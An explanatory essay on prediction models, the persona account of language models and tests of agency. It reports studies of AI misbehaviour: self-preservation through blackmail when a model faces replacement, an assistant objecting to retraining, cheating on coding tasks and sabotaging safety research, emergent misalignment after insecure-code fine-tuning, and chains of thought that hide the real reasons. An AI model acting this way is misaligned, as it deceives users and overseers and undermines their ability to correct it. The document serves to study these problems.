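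Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that tests of accuracy and fairness begin too late because they take the target as given. A model can pass all of them and still predict the wrong thing. They want ethics committees and journal editors to make researchers justify their choice of target, and they offer ten prompts for this. This seems right to me for the cost example, though a committee that shares the industry's assumptions may accept the industry's proxy.

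### Bail, and the outcomes that nobody observes

In bail cases, a judge who decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model could improve on judges' predictions. They found the comparison difficult because researchers know whether released defendants went on to commit crimes, but cannot know what the jailed ones would have done. If the model recommends releasing a man whom the judge jailed, his records may suggest that he is safe to release, but the judge may have noticed something in court that the records leave out. A lender has the same problem with the applicants it refused.

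Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their outcomes are on record. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's releases, use the model to hypothetically jail the riskiest until the jailing rate matches the strict judge's, and then compare the crime rates. The method gives no outcomes for defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

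In one simulation, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. These are simulated results from the top of the range, but they are a serious argument for delegating the prediction. Mullainathan, who worked on that study, later co-wrote a paper describing judges who release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and who treat similar cases differently from one day to the next.

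The model cannot choose between less crime and fewer people in jail, so people have to make that choice by setting the limit. Judges may also care about things that the target leaves out, such as whether a crime is violent. When a judge releases someone against the model's recommendation, she may think the prediction is wrong (a different *p*, in the loan example), or she may accept the prediction and be willing to take a greater risk (a different limit). Comparing judges with the model at the same release rate helps to separate these explanations, because any difference due only to the limit would then disappear.

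### A feed that ranks posts by clicks

A social media feed goes through the same steps many times a day for each user. The target is engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares. A model estimates how likely the user is to take each action on each post, a rule combines the estimates into a score, and the feed shows the posts with the highest scores. The user's next actions become training data.

Platforms choose this target for commercial reasons. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most platforms earn their money from advertising, so they need people to stay and look at advertisements.

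People also choose how much each kind of engagement counts. Suppose post A has a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a comment. If clicks and comments count equally, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.15, so A comes first. If a comment counts five times as much as a click, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.35, so B comes first. Facebook made this sort of change in 2018, giving more weight to active engagement in the name of "Meaningful Social Interactions".

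The evidence suggests that clicks are a poor proxy for what users value. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared the engagement-based ranking on Twitter (now X) with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports newer research that also found X's feed putting engagement first.

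In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds differed from the engagement-maximising one more than a random order did. What people say they want is also a proxy, since they may choose the news they think they ought to read. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that clicks simply reveal what people want.

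The feedback is stronger here than in lending, because the feed can change the behaviour it measures. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) proposes that people with more extreme views engage more actively, so their clicks push extreme posts up the ranking. More moderate people would then see those posts and interact with some of them, pushing the posts higher still. In the paper's experiments, participants behaved differently with a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement than with a neutral one. The experiments used hard news, which is unusually divisive, and participants may not have behaved as they would on a real platform.

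It is less certain whether the loop also changes people's opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) simulates users whose opinions affect what they watch, which in turn affects what the system recommends. Once there were about ten items of content, adding more had little effect on a population that was already polarised. The simulation shows how such a loop could work, but how realistic its users are depends on the model's assumptions.

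People can still change the ranking. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed and a feed the researchers designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Their feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive discussion. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This is encouraging because Cristianini and colleagues had doubted that anyone could turn such an aim into rules for a platform. But a feed that people enjoy just as much may still earn less from advertising, so a company may have reasons to keep the old ranking.

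### What the decision-engine description reveals, and where it helps less

Describing the hospital software as a calculation prompts a manager to ask what quantity it predicts, and the answer would have led to the problem. A manager who hears that the software "judged" White patients to be in greater need is more likely to look for prejudice in it and tell the supplier to remove race from the data, although race was never there. The word "judgement" also combines the prediction, the costs and the limit, although different people may be responsible for each. A data scientist can defend the probability of 0.12, but the lender's managers have to defend the limit of 0.10.

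The description is less useful when nobody can follow the calculation. In the loan model above, each missed payment adds 1.0 to the score, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, and a loan officer can explain this to an applicant. Many lenders could predict defaults better with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. But Zhou (2025), in *A Cost-Sensitive Method for Credit Card Default Prediction*, notes that such models often appear opaque to loan officers and regulators. In a large neural network, there may be no single number that corresponds to missed payments or any other named factor, so knowing that the network performs a calculation does not explain how it uses its inputs.

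People can still test such a network from outside by changing one fact about an applicant, keeping the rest the same and seeing how the probability changes. This shows whether the output depends on that fact in the cases they tried, but not why, or what would happen with a combination that nobody tested.

If a loan officer asks a chatbot whether to approve an application, it may recommend refusal without giving a probability, a cost or a limit. No one at the lender has chosen a target for lending or decided how bad a default is. The lender can recover some control by asking the chatbot only for a probability and applying its own limit. The lender would then have to check those probabilities against real repayments, as with any other model.

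## Do language models work like people, like calculators or like characters in a text?

### From predicting text to answering questions

A chatbot that recommends refusing a loan reaches its answer by predicting text. At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Jelinek's group at IBM got these probabilities by counting phrases. A modern network computes them, so it can continue sentences that nobody has written before.

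Marks and colleagues argue that predicting text well takes more than knowing common phrases. A network that continues a worked solution to 347 × 28 needs some way of multiplying. In a story that an early form of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has been quietly pursuing the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A network that took no account of his ambition would probably predict a different ending.

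That early form had only been through pre-training. Such a "base model" can work as a crude assistant if a developer gives it the beginning of a transcript, with a user's question followed by the label "Assistant", because the most likely continuation is an answer. In 2021, researchers made good answers more likely by putting fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the question. Post-training does this more reliably by changing the network's numbers so that helpful replies become likely without the examples.

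### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues think this description still holds after post-training, and that the network continues to write a character's lines. In their persona selection model, the network learns many characters, or personas, during pre-training. These include many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful and others rude or manipulative.

Post-training works as evidence about which Assistant is in the transcript. When developers train the network on a reply, it gives more weight to versions of the Assistant that would have given that reply and less to the others. Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further, so the same model can behave differently with different users.

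The reweighting resembles Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in. To take invented numbers, suppose a network gives a weight of 0.90 to an honest Assistant and 0.10 to a malicious one. A user asks for ordinary code, and developers train the network on a reply with a hidden security hole. If the honest Assistant would write such code 2% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time, the malicious one's new weight is

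(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.77

If the user had asked for insecure code, both Assistants would probably write it. If each did so 90% of the time, the malicious one's weight would stay at 0.10. Training does not literally do this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the comparison goes somewhat beyond the evidence. But the comparison explains why they expect the effect of the same code to depend on what the user asked for.

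This also explains why Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant in human terms. The network has to represent the Assistant's preferences, beliefs and aims to write its lines, so knowing them helps people predict the Assistant's behaviour. For example, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful questions, it will probably also object to retraining that would make it answer them. This reasoning does not extend to the network, since a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. In their short version, they write that the system "may or may not be human-like in its own right".

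They do not claim that the character explains everything, or that the network always stays in character. When someone sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with many lines of computer code, apparently because it treated the message as part of a program. Admitting such exceptions is honest, but it also makes the account harder to refute.

### How training on insecure code spread to other behaviour

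The best-known evidence comes from researchers outside Anthropic. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In some of these answers, it recommended that AI should enslave humanity.

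*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, describes a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not appear after training on secure code either. Writing insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the change, and it mattered what the code implied about whoever wrote it. The Bayes example shows the same pattern. A shallow calculator that copied its examples should have written bad code and otherwise stayed the same.

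Similarly, when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. This did not happen when the instructions had asked it to cheat. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

This result is easier to explain afterwards than it was to predict. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict it in a preregistered survey. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed polite, a supporter of the persona account could have said that the network had inferred a careless programmer. The paper offers another explanation, that a generally "evil" solution is more stable and efficient for the network than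 one confined to the training task. The persona account is compatible with this explanation, since a villainous character the network had already learned could be what makes the general solution efficient, but the explanation doesn't require it.

The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another possible explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion alone does not easily explain why training on the code did no damage when the user had asked for it. It also does not explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century and claimed that the United States had 38 states. That result has little to do with safety, but the persona account explains it well, because the people who used those names mostly lived then.

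Some behaviour that looks like an alien optimiser's may also come from a character. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with words about not revealing its secret goal, and it continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training is likely to have rewarded paperclips, but they are a standard goal for the machine in stories about AI takeover. (Whether such stories make later models worse is a separate question.)

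### Internal patterns that correspond to character traits

Other researchers have looked inside the networks at activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. They compare the activations on text that shows a trait with those on text that does not, and the difference gives them a "direction" for that trait. They can then measure how strongly the direction is present, or add it to the activations, which they call steering, and watch what the model does.

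In a 2025 study cited by Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misbehaviour in GPT-4o and found a pattern they named "toxic persona". The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so fine-tuning seems to have brought out a pattern the network already used for such characters. Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and saw the same shift along them whether an instruction or further training had produced the trait. The Assistant axis, which measures how Assistant-like a model is being, also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

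Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation because researchers change the pattern and the behaviour changes too. But researchers still choose the patterns' names, and McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics applies to a direction called "evil" as much as to a procedure called UNDERSTAND. Marks and colleagues add that patterns inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of them. Post-training does create some new patterns, though in one study these were under 1% of the total.

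Anthropic is describing its own product, so work on other companies' models is especially useful. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports direct support for the persona account, because simple classifiers could detect emotional content in base models as well as in post-trained ones. This supports the claim that the patterns come from pre-training. It is weaker evidence that a character controls the behaviour, since any network that learned to predict emotional text might have the same patterns.

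### Strange mistakes and a biased coin

Language models also make mistakes that would be odd in a knowledgeable person. Some models that were generally good at advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its private reasoning. It then answered that the sum was incorrect, immediately corrected itself, and apologised for the confusion.

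Marks and colleagues reply that a character can only be as good as its author. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not have known better. They think Haiku contradicted itself because the network had learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "no" to simple questions about sums. They compare this to an actor receiving inconsistent stage directions.

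The view that a language model plays a character is plausible, but it is hard to disprove, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the character and other behaviour counts as a poor performance of it. Studying the network's training gives better predictions of its mistakes. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) discusses findings by McCoy and colleagues that models' failures depend on how probable the examples and tasks are. A manager who asks only what a competent assistant would do has no reason to check whether the model can compare 9.11 with 9.9.

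Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, Claude would work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its most preferred tasks. If it landed tails, Claude would write a program to poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

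The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and sides, and the model usually favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. The base model gave each side a probability of about 50%. Post-training had therefore introduced a preference that affected the user's words, even though the Assistant was not supposed to be speaking. Someone who knew only the Assistant's character would not have expected it to affect the result of a coin flip.

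### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the Assistant character fully explains the model's behavior. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals and could drop the mask when that suited it. On this view, the network itself has acquired the preference seen in the coin test. Training a pleasant character would then give people very little control, because the network would decide when the character appears.

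At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation in which the Assistant is a character, and the network has no aims of its own. The coin result would then come from "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. If this is right, people can control the system largely by making sure the Assistant has good intentions, though they would still have to deal with its mistakes.

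In the intermediate "router" view, a simple mechanism selects characters, and the selection can serve a goal that none of them has. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know, but the system would still be deceiving the user, and an inspector who looked for a dishonest character would not find one. An assistant trained for engagement might switch characters in a similar way to keep people talking, much as a social media feed changes which posts it shows. To control such a system, people have to test how it behaves as a whole.

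Marks and colleagues lean away from the strong "shoggoth" view, in which the network has goals of its own behind the character it plays. They argue that training tends to reuse what a network already has, as evolution reused the same forelimb bones in different animals, and that the characters a network has already learned are a convenient way to produce an assistant. Outside a chat, models with post-training also behave much like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was sent a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. But programs that learn Go entirely from self-play try to win without drawing on any human character, so training can produce goals in other ways. Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to create more opportunities for such goals to form, and say their observations do not settle the matter.

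*Large language models as actors* (2025) relays a more sceptical argument from Colin Fraser, who played noughts and crosses against Claude. The network wrote Claude as a character who had considered every angle and was doing brilliantly, but Fraser felt that he was "playing against no one". He argues that a network can depict a character pursuing a goal without pursuing that goal itself. This is a good reason not to treat an assistant's account of its plans as a description of the network's plans. It is less reassuring when the model has tools, because if the character decides to send an email, a real email is sent.

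Researchers can also test whether preferences belong to the character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured the preferences of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, over 500 tasks, first without a persona and then with each of fifteen persona instructions. It looked for personas whose preferences differed measurably from the default Assistant's, and selected six for further tests. A preference that changes with the instruction probably belongs to the character, though one that remained under every instruction would be harder to explain that way.

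### Emotion concepts

AI assistants often write as if they had emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the cause in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. To get a direction for "afraid", they averaged the model's activations on the stories about fear, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

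One test used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less so, so the pattern must depend on what the number means. In another test, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" direction made it less likely.

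Representations of emotion can seriously affect a model's behaviour. In one set of fictional scenarios, the model learns that a company will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. This rose to 72% when researchers strengthened the representation of "desperate" and suppressed that of "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the opposite. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, adds that the released version rarely behaves this way.

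Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", and stress that they are not evidence that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in the activations. The patterns follow the emotion that is relevant at that point in the text, even if it is a fictional character's. Anthropic nevertheless argues that describing the model in human terms is essential for understanding it, and that developers could watch for signs of desperation as an early warning.

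Fernando (2026), in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, objects that an active representation of fear is not fear. A conversation about Paris activates a model's representations of food, but nobody concludes that the model is hungry. Fernando, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, also warns that AI companies have a commercial interest in blurring this distinction, because they can more easily avoid liability for a product that people regard as conscious. His objection is right about feelings but does not refute the claim about behaviour, and he accepts that researchers can use the representations to steer models and predict harmful actions.

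In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross challenge the word "functional" as well. In people, fear not only influences what they say but also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last. Goldenberg and Gross say nothing comparable happens in Claude, where each pass through the network has the same fixed structure. They also point out that emotions do not have consistent signatures in the human brain, so a consistent pattern for fear in a model looks more like a learned concept than an emotion.

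I find Goldenberg and Gross persuasive about the name, but they may be too quick to say that attention does not narrow. A language model computes how much weight to give each earlier word, and steering could change those weights. Researchers could measure whether it does, and Goldenberg and Gross say that evidence of lasting changes in processing would convince them. Whatever the patterns are called, developers can use them as warning signs in the meantime.

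### Does a model's explanation match what it did?

Another experiment from the same set as the blackmail study is more worrying for anyone who supervises a model by reading what it writes. Researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Strengthening the model's internal representation of "desperate" made it cheat more, sometimes while its reasoning read as calm and methodical.

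A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even for simple sums. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

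The character and calculator pictures each fit part of this result. The network developed its own way to add because training to predict text rewards right answers regardless of method. Its explanation is what a person in a text would say, since most written explanations of addition describe carrying. The mismatch between its method and its explanation does not by itself show that the model is unlike us, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers comparing identical stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right but explained their choice in terms of quality.

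Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before answering, and supervisors would like to read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is one, researchers put a hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently gave the answer the hint suggested without mentioning the hint. Other studies found that the text is more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem, as a person might need paper for long division. In others, the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled on its answer.

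*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) finds that larger models do not consistently explain themselves better. A model's answer depends more on its written steps when the problem requires a lot of computation, or when developers have trained the model specifically for reasoning. Larger models without this training often bypass the steps they write.

Models can also mislead in different ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied tasks in which models overrode a source they should have followed. Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65.1% of its chains of thought on such sources. GPT-4o mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. Claude's reasoning would look like responsible caution to a supervisor who read it without the original instruction.

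*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a more direct check. Researchers take the factors given as decisive in a model's explanation, change them in the question and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If a chatbot's answer gives one missed payment as the reason to refuse a loan, a lender can remove the missed payment and ask again. This can expose a false explanation, though it does not reveal how the network works.

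Outsiders usually cannot tell how well a given product does on such tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of results. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure different things, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety framework reports. Mayne and colleagues have tested 18 frontier models from outside, so comparing companies seems feasible.

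### Five human-centred assumptions

The name "chain of thought" suggests a person thinking aloud. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that researchers rely on such comparisons by default and miss other possibilities. They used software to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a model better than "it". The share of abstracts on language models with at least one sentence where the human pronoun fitted better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This measures how researchers write and cannot show that their methods are wrong, so Ibrahim and Cheng examine five assumptions to make that case.

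| Assumption | An alternative they discuss |
|---|---|
| Human-like methods are the best way for a model to do a task | Process text as raw bytes, or reason in the network's internal numbers instead of words |
| A model must reason about human values to be safe and helpful | Specify what each role requires, and keep outputs within set limits as engineers do with other control systems |
| Tests of ability should resemble tests for people | Design tests around the weaknesses that text prediction is likely to produce |
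| Human-like behaviour deserves human judgements or reveals human intentions | Treat deception as role-play and look for its causes in the training |
| Using a model is like talking to a person | Offer suggested inputs and guided steps in place of an open chat |

Ibrahim and Cheng agree that human comparisons are natural and have led to real advances, and they do not want to abolish them. Their alternative account of deception is also close to the persona account, since both treat the model as playing a role. The two groups of researchers differ mainly over what to do next. Marks and colleagues would ask what a training example implies about the Assistant's character, while Ibrahim and Cheng would rather study the data and training methods directly. The insecure-code experiment suggests that developers need to do both, because the character account helps to explain the result, but researchers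 had to make controlled changes to the data to find out when it occurs.

Some non-human alternatives would make control harder. A model that reasons in its internal numbers might solve certain problems better than one that has to use words, but its supervisors would have no written steps to read. Those steps are most informative on difficult problems, where supervisors most need to follow the reasoning.

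## Can a test show whether a system is an agent, and whether it is human-like?

### Dennett's chess computer

The argument over what lies behind a chatbot's character is partly about whether the network has goals, so a test for goals would help to settle it. Philosophers and computer scientists began looking for such a test when computers were much simpler. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways that someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move, which he called stances.

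From the physical stance, the player predicts the move from the laws of nature and the state of the hardware. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables, so people mostly use it to explain breakdowns, such as an unplugged computer failing to reply. From the design stance, the player assumes that every part works as designed and predicts the move by tracing the program's instructions. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for this, even for their own designers. From the intentional stance, the player supposes that the computer has certain information and goals, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to make it.

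People can switch between stances to suit their task. An opponent uses the intentional stance, a programmer improving the software uses the design stance, and a repairer uses the physical stance. Someone can use the intentional stance without thinking that the computer really has beliefs. Dennett pointed out that the predictions stay the same if people call the beliefs they ascribe to it "Intentional whatnots" instead.

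The stance assumes a good design, so its predictions fail where the design has a flaw, and the player cannot foresee the failure from the stance alone. This is why users are surprised when a language model ranks 9.11 above 9.9.

### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, went somewhat further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. An ascription can be legitimate but useless, and his thermostat example comes close to this. He allowed the thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not understand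 the concept of "too cold". McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he partly meant to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

Describing a system in terms of beliefs is more useful when the system is larger. Suppose a shared computer does not run a user's program. The staff can ask whether the system "believes" that the user has used up his quota or has just had his turn, and they can check each possibility while knowing little about the system's code. Even a complete listing of that code might not help them much, because they usually cannot see the system's current state, and simulating it could be far too slow.

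McCarthy's own heating system shows where explaining a machine by its beliefs stops working. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the room was cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, because the fault was a stuck valve. Ascribing beliefs gave him hypotheses to rule out, but the repair required a plumber working from what Dennett calls the physical stance.

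Dennett, then, takes ascribing beliefs to a system to mean claiming that its behaviour can be predicted that way. McCarthy thought that such an ascription also describes the machine's state, and can do so badly. He wanted the ascribed beliefs to be fairly consistent, to change sensibly with new information, and to account for behaviour that serves the machine's goals. He also wanted to ascribe as few beliefs as possible, which means ascribing none to a stone.

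The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter standard, the "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensations. Saying that it wants food shows what all this behaviour has in common, which a physiological account would probably not do. A thermostat has one mechanism that does one thing, so saying that it wants a warm room adds very little.

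### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. An observer watches what a system does and works out how probable that behaviour would be under each description. Starting from even odds, Bayes's rule gives

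P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's moves each depend on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability each description gave the triangle's path. A lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

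| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |
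| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. An inefficient agent can still pass the test if no simple rule about nearby squares explains its path better, as the 66-step route shows.

The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. When they assumed a single fixed goal, the agent description's score worsened from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device description scored better. They accept this dependence and use the phrase "relative definition of agency" in their subtitle.

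Their comparison explains why a purely reactive system can still be easier to describe as an agent than as a device. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The Finnish credit score is easier to describe as a device, because its rule fits on a page and attributing a goal to it would add nothing.

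### Would the system have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau's method relies only on what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water just as well as something designed to stop it. The paper also points out that a system with a single yes-or-no choice behaves too simply for the method to work.

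Their own definition of an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so the firm is an agent.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

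0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing left then gives the 0.70 chance, and a mouse that has had enough tries to learn this will choose left. It has adapted to a change in what its actions do, so it passes the test. Researchers can also find out what it is after by cutting the link between its position and the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

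A thermostat fails the test on its own. Suppose it switches the heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. At 18°C the thermostat still switches the heater on, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. If the designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat to do the opposite, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent.

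The same thing happens with a controller that learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. During training, a program switches the heater on and off at different temperatures and scores a point for every minute the room stays near 20°C. With a normal heater, it learns to switch on when the room is cold. If the developers reverse the heater's effect and train it again, it learns to switch on when the room is hot. The training process has adapted, so it is an agent. But if the developers train the controller with a normal heater, freeze the policy it has learned and install it, and somebody then reverses the heater, the controller will chill a cold room just as the thermostat did. A frozen policy like this is generally not an agent under this definition.

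We can't say whether the heating controller is an agent, then, until we specify whether its training is part of the system. This matters in practice because a controller that has stopped learning repeats its mistake until a person notices, while one that keeps learning in the building may find its own way around the change, even if people made the change on purpose.

Language models complicate this because developers usually stop changing a model's weights after training, but the model can still respond to new information it reads. If a chatbot ran the heating and someone told it that the heater now cools, it would probably leave the heater off in a cold room without retraining. It would then pass the test by itself, at least for changes it can read about.

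The result also depends on what the researcher measures. Someone who left the cheese out of the mouse experiment would conclude that the mouse simply wanted to be on the right. Kenton and colleagues found a less obvious case in a proposal for safer recommender systems. The proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers commonly build such a model from past clicks. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change the predicted clicks, which would change what the system recommends. On this reading, the system would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

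### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Economists have an older test, which checks whether someone's choices are consistent. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, they should prefer tea to water. When all of someone's preferences fit together like this, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes they prefer.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this test to 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", showed the models pairs of them and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

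Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a mean of 1.0, *y* has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(0.6), so the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time.

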